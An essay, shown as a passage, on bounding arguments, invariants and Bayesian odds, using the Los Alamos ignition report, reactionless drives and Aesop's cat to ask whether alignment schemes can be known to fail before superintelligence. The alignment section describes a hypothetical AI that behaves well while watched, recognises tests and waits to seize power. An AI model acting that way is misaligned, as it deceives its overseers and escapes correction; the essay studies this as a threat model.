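# Confidence without full calculation: bounding arguments and whether AI alignment schemes will fail

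## Knowing an answer without working it out

A bounding argument answers a question by showing that a quantity is at most, or at least, a certain value, without calculating the quantity itself. A structural argument answers a question from a property that every case shares, without examining any case in detail. Mathematicians, physicists and engineers use both. Both also figure in a dispute over whether anyone can know in advance that a proposed method for controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people will fail, or that it will work.

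It is possible to know that 3,847 × 9,215 is odd without working out the product, 35,450,105, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so the two have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their product is 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1, or 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is also one more than an even number. This is true whatever the values of a and b, so the proof covers every pair of odd numbers, including pairs too long for any computer to multiply.

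Another question is whether the product of 3,847 and 9,215 exceeds 40 million. Knowing that the product is odd doesn't help, but rounding both numbers up gives an upper bound. Since 3,847 is less than 4,000 and 9,215 is less than 10,000, the product is less than 40 million. The same bound would not settle whether the product exceeds 36 million.

Calculating the product answers any question about it. The bound and the algebra take little work because they leave out most of the information, so whoever uses them has to make sure they leave out nothing relevant. They also provide a check on calculation. Someone who multiplies two odd numbers and gets an even result knows there is a mistake before finding it, and physicists reject designs for perpetual-motion machines for much the same reason.

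### Predictable outcomes, unpredictable paths

Outside arithmetic, people often know where a process will end without knowing how it will get there. Eliezer Yudkowsky used chess to examine this kind of knowledge in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their moves. He would guess the same next move for either player, because he would name whatever looked best to him. He says his belief that Kasparov is the better player is about how the game will end. He puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won than on draws or wins for Mr. G, and a defeat for Kasparov would count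 against the belief.

His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident from a different starting point. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

Readers commented under the essay that this is less remarkable than it sounds. One pointed out that everybody knows a pinball will drop into the hole at the bottom, though nobody can compute its path through the bumpers. Another said that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable for as long as it works. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. A reader of a later repost added that each coin toss is unpredictable, yet out of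 10,000 fair tosses the number of heads will fall between 4,800 and 5,200 more than 99.99% of the time.

The readers are right that none of this requires intelligence. But their examples are predictable for different reasons, so the predictions fail under different conditions. The total of the coin tosses is predictable because independent deviations cancel. If the coins were glued together so that they all landed alike, the total would be all heads or none. A pinball ends in the hole because its routes lead downhill, unless a fault in the machine gives it a place to lodge. The thermostat and the driver keep correcting deviations from a target, so a forecast is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of that target. A passenger who is mistaken about where the driver wants to go will get the destination wrong, however skilled the driver is.

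Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, start from this kind of prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Its introduction, which Quirk quotes in his review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water is an easy call, but predicting where each of its molecules will be in ten minutes is a hard one. Similarly, it is easy to predict that a given lottery ticket will lose but hard to predict which numbers will be drawn. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible tickets, so any one ticket loses with a probability above 99.99999%, however its buyer chose the numbers.

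Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed what he found. The list includes the claims that the chess program Stockfish will beat you, that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and that superhuman AI will make humanity extinct, though the book describes exactly how a superintelligence would win as a hard call. The list also includes an easy call that was wrong. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

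Quirk thinks the comparison with physics gives the book's conclusion an unjustified "natural law" level of confidence. He accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to. We can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game because we know that he is strong and, from the rules and customs of chess, that he is trying to win. A superintelligence's strength is enough to predict that it *could* win, but predicting that it *will* destroy humanity also requires a claim about its aims. That claim is much harder to establish than the claim that an ice cube will melt, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it separately, on the grounds that training does not reliably give an AI the aims its makers wanted.

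### Credence and the weight of evidence

Few conclusions outside mathematics are certain, so it helps to measure confidence. A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Credences are often easier to work with as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a credence when evidence comes in. For a claim H and evidence E, it states that P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. Write the same equation for "not H", divide the first by the second, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

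new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a spectator who cannot judge chess moves watches a masked player who is either the world champion or an ordinary grandmaster, and gives a credence of 20% to the player being the champion. The player then beats a strong opponent. If the champion wins such games 60% of the time and an ordinary grandmaster 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2 and the credence from 20% to 33%. Four straight wins would multiply the original odds by 16 and raise the credence to 80%, provided that, for either kind of player, winning one game does not make winning the next more likely. The spectator can reach this credence without understanding any of the moves. Evidence with a likelihood ratio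 of 1, such as an opening that both kinds of player choose equally often, leaves the credence unchanged.

### What makes a claim hard to test

A claim is hard to test when nobody can practically obtain evidence with a likelihood ratio far from 1. Sometimes the test is impossible. France fell in 1940 after German troops came through the Ardennes forest, which the Maginot Line of French border fortifications did not cover. We can sensibly ask whether a longer line would have saved the country, but we can't rerun the war to find out.

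Other tests are possible but too dangerous to run. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. As Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026), its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The test corrected the designers' estimate, but it caused harm that a correct estimate might have prevented.

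The rates of rare events are hard to estimate from experience. Suppose one reactor design melts down on average once in 10,000 years, and another is ten times safer. The probability of a century without a meltdown is about 99% under the first design and 99.9% under the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so a hundred years without a meltdown barely help to tell which design one has.

Sometimes people can test as much as they like, but only in conditions unlike those that matter. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that propellant vapour had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.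 Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but they cannot reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

### Alignment schemes and the first critical try

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, includes economic, scientific and military ability in this. No such system exists. An *alignment scheme* is a proposed method for making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, for example, accepts that developers may build a misaligned model and prioritizes safeguards to catch and correct it, as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a bad throw out of the gutter.

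Whether an alignment scheme "fails" depends on the standard it is held to, and Yudkowsky's is low. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting disaster, he would accept a powerful AI that does one pivotal piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. When he predicts that schemes will fail, he means that they will fall short of even that standard.

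His main reason for calling such predictions hard to check is the *first critical try*, the first use of a scheme on a system that could do irreversible harm if the scheme fails. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the history of AI at this point. Before it, the systems are too weak to kill everyone, so researchers can experiment and survive their mistakes. After it, a scheme has to work on systems that could kill everyone if they preferred to, and researchers will have run all their experiments on weaker ones.

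They compare this to vetting a co-worker, Bob, for dictator of a country by making him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Good behaviour in this trial is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an honest Bob would behave well with a probability of 99%, and a power-hungry but patient Bob with a probability of 95%. Good behaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 1.04 in favour of honesty, which raises a 50% credence in his honesty to 51%. Bad behaviour would be much stronger evidence, since it is five times as probable from the power-hungry Bob and would cut that credence to 17%, but a patient Bob would rarely behave badly during the trial.

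This conclusion depends heavily on the 95% figure. If an untrustworthy Bob gave himself away half the time, one clean trial would have a likelihood ratio of about 2, and ten independent clean trials would have a combined ratio above 900. The strength of the evidence from clean trials therefore depends on how an untrustworthy AI would behave under observation. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* argues that the most advanced AI systems probably know when someone is testing them, and that an AI which does not think it can escape or take over may not try.

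Researchers could give an AI a fake opportunity to seize power and see whether it takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI fooled by fake weapons is a different system from one that understands real ones, so predicting the second from the first requires a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. They add that nobody has tested such a theory on an AI that could really seize power. As a warning, they cite Newtonian mechanics, which passed every kind of test for two centuries but fails at speeds near that of light. The only early signs of a problem were small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit.

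Yudkowsky spends much of the *Irretrievability* essay correcting a misreading of the phrase "one try." He accepts that work on weaker systems can teach us something. NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes and would have failed sooner without those lessons. He also thinks the difficulty remains even when there is a means of repair. The Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive new software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA lost contact with it for good.

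His critics mostly grant that there will be a first critical try, but they dispute how much carries over to it. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one critic conceded that the safe and dangerous conditions differ, but argued that they might be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A researcher who replied under the *Irretrievability* essay expected preparation with weaker AIs to change the probability of catastrophe substantially, and said the disagreement was quantitative and the essay did nothing to settle it. That seems right. Mars Observer and the machine in Australia show that a gap between test and use can be fatal but need not be, and neither example measures the gap between present AI systems and a superintelligence.

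The difficulty of testing therefore affects both critics and supporters of a scheme, since neither can point to a result. Critics need some other ground for confidence that it will fail. Yudkowsky's essay *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026) proposes that a plan may contain a hard step that it cannot do without and that nobody knows how to carry out, and that a critic who sees this step can lose hope in the plan before hearing the rest. He allows that such a step may be merely difficult, and may even have an answer that makes the problem disappear. Supporters need a reason to expect that what held for weaker systems will hold for a far stronger one.

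The position between these two is to admit that one does not know. That is enough for some decisions. Quirk, for example, thinks that nobody should build a superintelligence whether the chance of disaster is 10%, 50% or 90%. But doubting that a scheme will work is much weaker than knowing that it will fail, and a credence of 50% supports only the doubt. How could anyone know, before the first critical try, that an alignment scheme will fail, or that it will work?

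## Settling a question with an upper or lower bound

Settling a question with a bound means fixing the threshold that decides it, replacing each unknown quantity with a value that errs against the conclusion, and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose eight people want to use a lift with a limit of 1,000 kg. Nobody knows their weights, but if none of them weighs more than 120 kg, they weigh at most 960 kg together and the lift can carry them. Their real total is probably nearer 600 kg, but the question can be answered without a more accurate estimate.

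To show that a lift is overloaded, one has to underestimate the load instead. If twenty adults squeeze in and each weighs at least 55 kg, the load is at least 1,100 kg. Using average weights would not prove that the lift is overloaded or that it is within its limit, because the people in it may be heavier or lighter than average.

### The mice and the cat

Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* is named after an Aesop fable in which mice live in fear of a cat. A young mouse suggests hanging a bell around the cat's neck so they can hear it coming, and the others are delighted until an old mouse asks who will do it. In Yudkowsky's continuation, the young mouse proposes a meeting to choose the volunteer, a bell that rings at any angle and a collar with glow-in-the-dark paint. The old mouse answers that a mouse would need about five seconds to loop the collar around the cat's neck, and the cat kills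 any approaching mouse within half a second.

A mouse can fasten the bell only if the ratio of the time it needs to the time it has is at most 1. The old mouse's estimates give a ratio of 10. Both estimates are guesses, so we should test his conclusion by supposing that mice are quicker and the cat slower than he thinks. If he is wrong by a factor of three about each, the job takes 1.67 seconds and the mouse has 1.5, which is still not enough. The answer changes only if his errors multiply to at least ten, so the mice do not need to time the cat more precisely. If the estimates had been five seconds and four, a modest error in either could have reversed the answer.

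The argument applies only to a single mouse working beside a cat that is awake, so it doesn't rule out a plan that changes any of those conditions. The old mouse wonders about belling the cat while it sleeps, when it might lower its head and lie still, and the half-second figure would no longer apply. This plan has other problems, since the mice don't know where the cat sleeps, or whether it sleeps at all, and a mouse might wake it. Yudkowsky still thinks the plan is worth exploring, because these new problems might have solutions even though the original one does not.

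Commenters on the essay suggested other ways to bell the cat. One proposed building a trap that attaches the bell with no mouse present, persuading the cat's owners to attach it, or drugging the cat's food. Another mourned the ten of "eleven Brave Companions" who died belling the cat. If the cat takes half a second to kill each mouse, ten deaths give the eleventh mouse exactly the five seconds it needs. Yudkowsky congratulated this reader on putting the key insight in one sentence.

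None of these plans shows that the old mouse miscalculated. The trap and the owners remove the need for a mouse to go near the cat, the drug slows the cat down, and adding eleven companions removes the assumption that the mouse works alone. The reader who proposed the trap pointed out that the cat's deadliness is only "a summary of costly observations", not a conservation law. The mice made those observations by losing friends to a waking cat, so they may not apply to a sleeping one.

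### Plans whose steps must all succeed

Bounds work for probabilities too. Suppose a plan has three steps that must all succeed, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Out of 100 equally likely outcomes, the first step fails in 10, the second in 20 and the third in 70. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 10 and the 20 fall entirely within the 70, and the plan succeeds in the remaining 30. If the failures don't overlap at all, the plan never succeeds, because 10 + 20 + 70 = 100. The probability of success is therefore between 0 and 0.3, and no narrower range follows from the three numbers alone.

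For n steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because all the steps cannot succeed together more often than the least likely one succeeds. The lower bound comes from the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Step i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the probability that at least one step fails is at most

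(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ) = n − (p₁ + … + pₙ)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower bound, with 0 in place of any negative result.

If the steps are independent, meaning that success in some does not change the probability of success in the others, we can multiply their probabilities: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. This estimate lies between the two Fréchet bounds, but it requires independence, whereas the bounds hold however the steps are related.

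The upper bound explains why the old mouse isn't interested in glow-in-the-dark paint. Even if the mice make the first two steps of the plan above certain to succeed, the plan's chance of success is still at most 0.3. Assuming independence, perfecting those steps raises the plan's chance from 0.216 to 0.3, whereas raising the third step's probability from 0.3 to 0.9 would have raised it to 0.648. The gain is even smaller if the third step has a probability of 0.01. Perfecting the other two then adds less than 0.003, and no work on them could add more than 0.01 unless it also helped with the third. The paint may save time later if somebody finds a way to reach the cat's neck, but until then it does almost nothing for the plan.

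The union bound is also useful by itself. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, any of which can wreck it, and each part has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year. The machine then has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that year. This bound holds even if parts tend to fail together, such as in a heatwave, as long as the one-in-a-million figure already accounts for heatwaves.

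Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps is also valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. For two steps, P(A and B) always equals P(A) × P(B | A). The mistake is using P(B) instead of P(B | A). Suppose a forecaster gives an unusual candidate a 50% chance in each of six primary elections and multiplies these to get a 1.6% chance of winning them all. A candidate who wins the first primary is probably more popular than the forecaster thought. If the chance of winning rises to 60% after one victory, then to 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product is 13.6%, almost nine times as high. The Fréchet bounds would have been a useful warning, because they allow any answer from 0 to 50% when all six probabilities are 50%.

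Yudkowsky has called this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. It makes almost any outcome look improbable, whether a disaster or a success, because each added stage is another probability to multiply.

People who make this mistake often also leave out other routes to the same result. The mice might also escape the cat by moving to another house. If the bell has a 30% chance of saving them and the move has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works is at least 40% and, by the union bound, at most 70%. So a limit on the bell's chance of saving the mice doesn't limit their overall chance of survival.

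### Could a nuclear bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists used a bound to answer a much more serious question during and after the Second World War. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very improbable, but that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. A year after the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case against ignition in a classified Los Alamos report.

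The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which hot air loses energy as radiation. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The three physicists called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the atmosphere cannot burn in this way.

At these temperatures, air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei heat the electrons by colliding with them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. A region large enough to trap the X-rays would not keep burning either, because the reactions supply far too little energy to fill it with radiation at the required temperature.

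The gain was more uncertain, so the physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they had doubts. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Most other outcomes release less, and the one that releases more gives it off as gamma rays, which would not keep the reaction going. They also assumed that all this energy stayed where the reaction produced it.

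Physicists use a *cross-section*, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, to calculate how often nuclei react. The report had no measurements for nitrogen, so it used the area implied by the size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, where a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. This assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. One version of the calculation used the same figure even for slow collisions, in which electrical repulsion keeps nearly all nuclei apart.

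Each nucleus then gains energy at the rate

gain = ½ × N × (average of σv) × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, about 4 × 10¹⁹ in air, σ is the cross-section and v is the relative speed of two nuclei. The ½ avoids counting each collision twice. With a constant cross-section, this comes to 0.42√T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. (Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies. One MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.) At 10 MeV the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus.

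At the lower temperatures, the loss is thousands of times greater than the gain once the calculation allows for electrical repulsion. This safety factor falls as the air gets hotter, down to 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature. But the margin at 10 MeV is thin, and a cross-section of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have eliminated it.

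No bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV, so the physicists did not have to rely on that margin. Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so they would carry much of the energy out of a ball of hot air with a smaller radius. A ball with a radius of 57 metres contains about 3 × 10³¹ nuclei. At 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so heating them all would take as much energy as 17,000 megatons of TNT, even ignoring the electrons. The first bomb released about 20 kilotons, over 800,000 times less, and by the report's estimate at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air like this. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, released 50 megatons in 1961.

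The report's main comparison also leaves out an effect that makes a chain reaction less likely. X-rays leaving a large enough ball of hot air would collide with electrons, gain energy from them and carry it off. The physicists used this effect, a form of Compton scattering, to argue that even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction.

Two barns, one of the report's pessimistic values, is not a mathematical limit. To slow neutrons, some nuclei are effectively targets thousands of times larger than their physical size, so the report needed physical grounds for thinking that nitrogen nuclei would not be such large targets for each other. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure reactions between nitrogen nuclei, though for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke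 write that these measurements showed fusion to be less probable than the report had assumed. They also note that a bomb heats the atmosphere to only a few million degrees, while 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees.

A comparison like this covers only the processes that its authors include. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered hydrogen as well as nitrogen, in case a bomb raised clouds of steam from the ocean, and found that hydrogen could not add significantly to the gain. But Wiescher and Langanke point to a reaction that the report left out, in which neutrons from the bombs turned atmospheric nitrogen into radiocarbon. By the 1960s the tests had doubled the proportion of radiocarbon in the air. This reaction could not ignite anything, but nobody could have learned of it from the safety factor.

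The worry returned, and required new calculations, when the military began testing bombs under water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen, and again with the far more powerful hydrogen bombs. The report itself ends by acknowledging a remote chance that the air could burn in some less simple way. It recommends further work because the argument is complex and has little experimental support.

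### When a bound is too loose

A vacuous bound is true but too loose to settle anything. The lower bound of 0 for the three-step plan was vacuous, since no probability is below 0. If each of the machine's 1,000 parts had a 1% chance of failing, the union bound would be 10, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Long plans tend to have vacuous lower bounds even when every step is likely to work. Ten steps that each have a 0.95 chance of working give a lower bound of 0.5. Twenty such steps give a lower bound of 0, even though they would all succeed 36% of the time if they were independent.

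When a bound fails to settle a question, that is not evidence for the opposite answer. If ten people get into the lift, the limit of 120 kg per person allows a load of 1,200 kg, which is over the lift's capacity. But the lift may not be overloaded, since ten people of 75 kg each would weigh only 750 kg.

More pessimistic values make a bound safer but less useful, and the exaggerations multiply. Someone who multiplies five uncertain quantities and doubles each one to be safe may get an answer 32 times too high. Each doubling may be sensible, but together they may describe a situation that never occurs. The ignition report's exaggerations left a wide margin at low temperatures but a narrow one at 10 MeV. Tripling the cross-section for extra safety would have reduced the safety factor there to about 0.5. The comparison of rates would then have been inconclusive at that temperature, and the argument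 would have had to rest entirely on the energy that a bomb can deliver. A better way to gain confidence is to replace the assumption that loosens the bound most with a measurement, as the Oak Ridge experiments did for the cross-section.

Whether a bound is tight enough also depends on the threshold. An upper bound of 30% on a plan's chance of success is enough to reject it for anyone who requires even odds, as Yudkowsky does when he asks for an alignment scheme with a less than 50% chance of catastrophe. The same bound doesn't settle the question for someone who would accept a 20% chance of success, because the real figure could be 29% or 2%.

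## Rejecting a design without finding its flaw

A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right area to cover the board. In 1946 the philosopher Max Black asked whether they can be arranged to cover it. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time, since even the uncut board has 12,988,816 complete coverings.

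The colours of the squares give the answer much faster. Opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing corners are white, the board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones. Every domino covers one of each, so the number of black squares covered minus the number of white squares covered starts at 0 and stays at 0. Covering the whole board would make it 2. A property that every permitted step leaves unchanged is called an *invariant*, and no sequence of steps can change it.

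If somebody sends us a drawing of a complete covering, we know from the invariant, even before looking, that it contains a mistake, but we don't know where. Perhaps two dominoes overlap, or one lies across two squares of the same colour.

Counting colours can prove that a tiling is impossible, but not that one exists. If both neighbours of a corner square are removed from a full board, along with two squares of the corner's colour from elsewhere, 30 squares of each colour remain, but no domino can cover the isolated corner.

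### A drive that pushes against nothing

*Cat-Belling Problems* applies the same reasoning to a spaceship engine. In the 1990s, a man whom Yudkowsky calls Mr. L told the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, that he had designed a drive that produced thrust without expelling anything. Such a drive seems to violate conservation of momentum, the law that a system's total momentum (mass times velocity) stays constant unless something outside pushes or pulls on it. A rocket gains forward momentum only by giving its exhaust an equal amount backwards.

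Mr. L's animation showed weights circling the inside of a cylinder. They sped up at the top and slowed down at the bottom, so they went down the right side faster than they came up the left. A faster weight presses harder against a curved wall, and Mr. L expected the difference to push the ship to the right.

Tracking a 1 kg weight that moves at 3 metres per second on the right and 1 metre per second on the left shows what is missing. The table gives momentum in kg·m/s, with rightward momentum positive.

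| Part of the circuit | Change in the weight's momentum | Momentum given to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand wall turns the weight from 3 m/s rightwards to 3 m/s leftwards | −6 | +6 |
| The mechanism at the bottom slows it to 1 m/s leftwards | +2 | −2 |
| The left-hand wall turns it to 1 m/s rightwards | +2 | −2 |
| The mechanism at the top speeds it up to 3 m/s rightwards | +2 | −2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

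The two walls together give the ship 4 units of rightward momentum, which is the thrust that Mr. L noticed. The mechanisms that change the weight's speed give the ship 4 units of leftward momentum.

When other members pointed this out, Mr. L replied that he already knew. He had designed complicated "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling exactly, and he had an Excel spreadsheet in which the net thrust was not zero. The compensators were his trade secret, so nobody else could see the spreadsheet.

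Yudkowsky asks how we can be sure that the spreadsheet is wrong, even if Mr. L had won a Nobel Prize in physics. By Newton's third law, if part *i* of a machine pushes part *j* with a force Fᵢⱼ, then part *j* pushes back with an equal and opposite force, so Fᵢⱼ + Fⱼᵢ = 0. The machine's total momentum P changes at a rate equal to the sum of all these forces:

dP/dt = sum over all pairs of (Fᵢⱼ + Fⱼᵢ) = 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0

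A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs and a machine with 100 parts has 4,950, but every pair contributes zero to the change in total momentum. Compensators are more parts, so the pairs they add also contribute zero. Light and electromagnetic fields carry momentum too, but the total still doesn't change when theirs is included. A spreadsheet that adds up ordinary mechanical interactions and gets anything other than zero must contain an error, most likely because its author made the design so complicated that he lost track of a term.

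Sceptics can also use the proof to ask which interaction in the machine fails to conserve momentum. Mr. L needed only one, and he could have described it without the rest of the machine. Yudkowsky says he would lose hope as soon as the answer turned to complicated wheels and gears, because an inventor who understood the objection would have gone straight to the part that overcame it.

### White swans and moving parts

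Yudkowsky also imagines a better reply for Mr. L. Physicists believe in conservation of momentum because nobody has ever seen a closed system change its own momentum. But Europeans had just as consistently seen only white swans until a Dutch expedition found black ones in Australia in 1697, so perhaps the drive is the first observed exception to conservation of momentum.

The trouble with this reply is that "all swans are white" was a generalization about whole swans. Nobody had derived it from what was known about feathers, so a swan of another colour would not contradict that knowledge. The rule that a machine cannot change its own momentum, by contrast, follows from a rule about how its parts interact. Mr. L's design may have been new, but its weights and bearings were ordinary, and the drive could work only if one of them behaved as no such part ever had. The evidence against it therefore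 includes every collision and spring anyone has measured, as well as the failures of earlier drives.

The rule about parts is a generalization from experience, and it could have exceptions. Yudkowsky grants that momentum might not be conserved in a spaceship painted a certain exact shade of green. This is very unlikely but logically possible. An experiment could reveal such an exception, but a spreadsheet could not, because it contains only the physics its author put into it. An inventor who claims to have calculated a net thrust from the known laws has therefore made a mistake, although one who claims to have discovered new physics may be right, however improbable the claim.

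In *The Challenge To Create The Space Drive*, NASA researcher Millis keeps these claims apart. He starts by saying that propulsion without propellant requires a scientific breakthrough. He then describes seven hypothetical drives to identify the unsolved problem that each presents, such as finding a way to interact asymmetrically with the electromagnetic fluctuations of empty space. The table of zeros does not refute a proposal like this, because it openly depends on an interaction that nobody has yet found.

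A claim to have a working device needs a different check, because a device on a table or floor is not a closed system. In a memorandum for people who review such submissions, Millis and Thomas explain that machines with oscillating masses can appear to produce thrust because of differences in friction. If the mass moves gently one way and jerks back the other, friction may hold the machine still during the gentle stroke but not during the jerk, so the machine creeps along by pushing against the floor. They recommend that reviewers first ask for a test in which the device sits on a pendulum's level platform and keeps the pendulum deflected. The device can rock the pendulum back and forth without producing thrust, but holding it to one side takes a steady net force.

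### The half that nobody had built

The physicist Richard Feynman sometimes had to judge machines of this sort for people considering investing in them. *Cat-Belling Problems* reproduces a 1997 email in which his son Carl described this. Carl labels the stories "Childhood recollections, untainted by fact-checking", so they are better as illustrations than as history.

He recalls that his father divided perpetual-motion machines into three kinds. Some violate the first law of thermodynamics, conservation of energy. Others violate the second law, that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The third kind, "Those Other Perpetual Motion Machines", supposedly draw their energy from unknown physics.

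One machine was meant to take heat from the air and use it to run a generator. Its makers had built half of it, which worked as far as they could test it, and wanted money to finish the rest. The father and son went through the very complex plans and found that the unbuilt half included a "heat exchanger" that was supposed to take in warm freon (a refrigerant) and cool air, and put out hot freon and cold air.

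This component's fault is that heat would flow from something cool to something warmer with nothing driving it, even though no energy would be created. When an amount of heat Q leaves a body at absolute temperature T, the body's entropy falls by Q/T, and when Q enters, it rises by Q/T. Suppose the exchanger moved 1,000 joules from air at 290 kelvin (17°C) to freon at 310 kelvin (37°C). The air would lose 3.45 joules per kelvin of entropy and the freon would gain only 3.23, so the total would fall by 0.22.

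A refrigerator's motor has to do work to move heat from cold to warm. At these temperatures, moving 1,000 joules takes at least 69 joules of work. An engine running on the resulting temperature difference could recover at most the same 69 joules, which leaves nothing for the generator.

The Feynmans knew from the second law, before they opened the plans, to look for a component that lowered total entropy. The law also meant that the successful tests were very weak evidence that the full design would work. The half without the heat exchanger would have worked equally well whether or not anyone could build the exchanger, so its success had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

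Carl Feynman thought that machines of the third kind deserved much more serious investigation, since someone might discover a new source of energy. He recalls that at a public demonstration of one around 1970, his father found an electric cord running from its back to a wall socket. The claim of new physics failed the easy test of unplugging the machine.

Entropy can rise, so it is not an invariant, but one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that it still makes sense to ask the designer of such a machine where the entropy goes down. Another supplied the word *monovariant* for a quantity that can change in only one direction. The number of pieces in a chess game, for example, can fall but never rise, so a game that is down to ten pieces cannot return to a position with twelve. The second law is less strict than the rules of chess because entropy is statistical, but in a machine large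 enough to see, the chance of a measurable fall in entropy is negligible.

A third commenter proposed a more general form, which combines constraints on individual steps with a proof that the goal is unreachable if every step obeys them. Any successful plan must then break a constraint somewhere. For example, a walker who never climbs more than 300 metres in an hour cannot climb 3,000 metres in five hours. Any five-hour schedule for that climb must include at least one hour of 600 metres or more, and we can fairly ask which hour that is.

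### When to ask which step breaks the rule

In a comment on *Cat-Belling Problems*, cousin_it suggested that it is fair to ask which step of a design violates an invariant only if the person asking can name the invariant. He gave two mathematical examples and left it to others to find out whether alignment has such an invariant.

In his example of a bad question, Alice has a 14-step proof of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system such as arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement. Bob asks which step deals with the essential difficulty. Alice answers that every step is elementary and that together they work. Bob has no reason to expect one special step. If he defines the difficulty as the number of steps left, each step reduces it by one, so it doesn't stay constant until a special step overcomes it.

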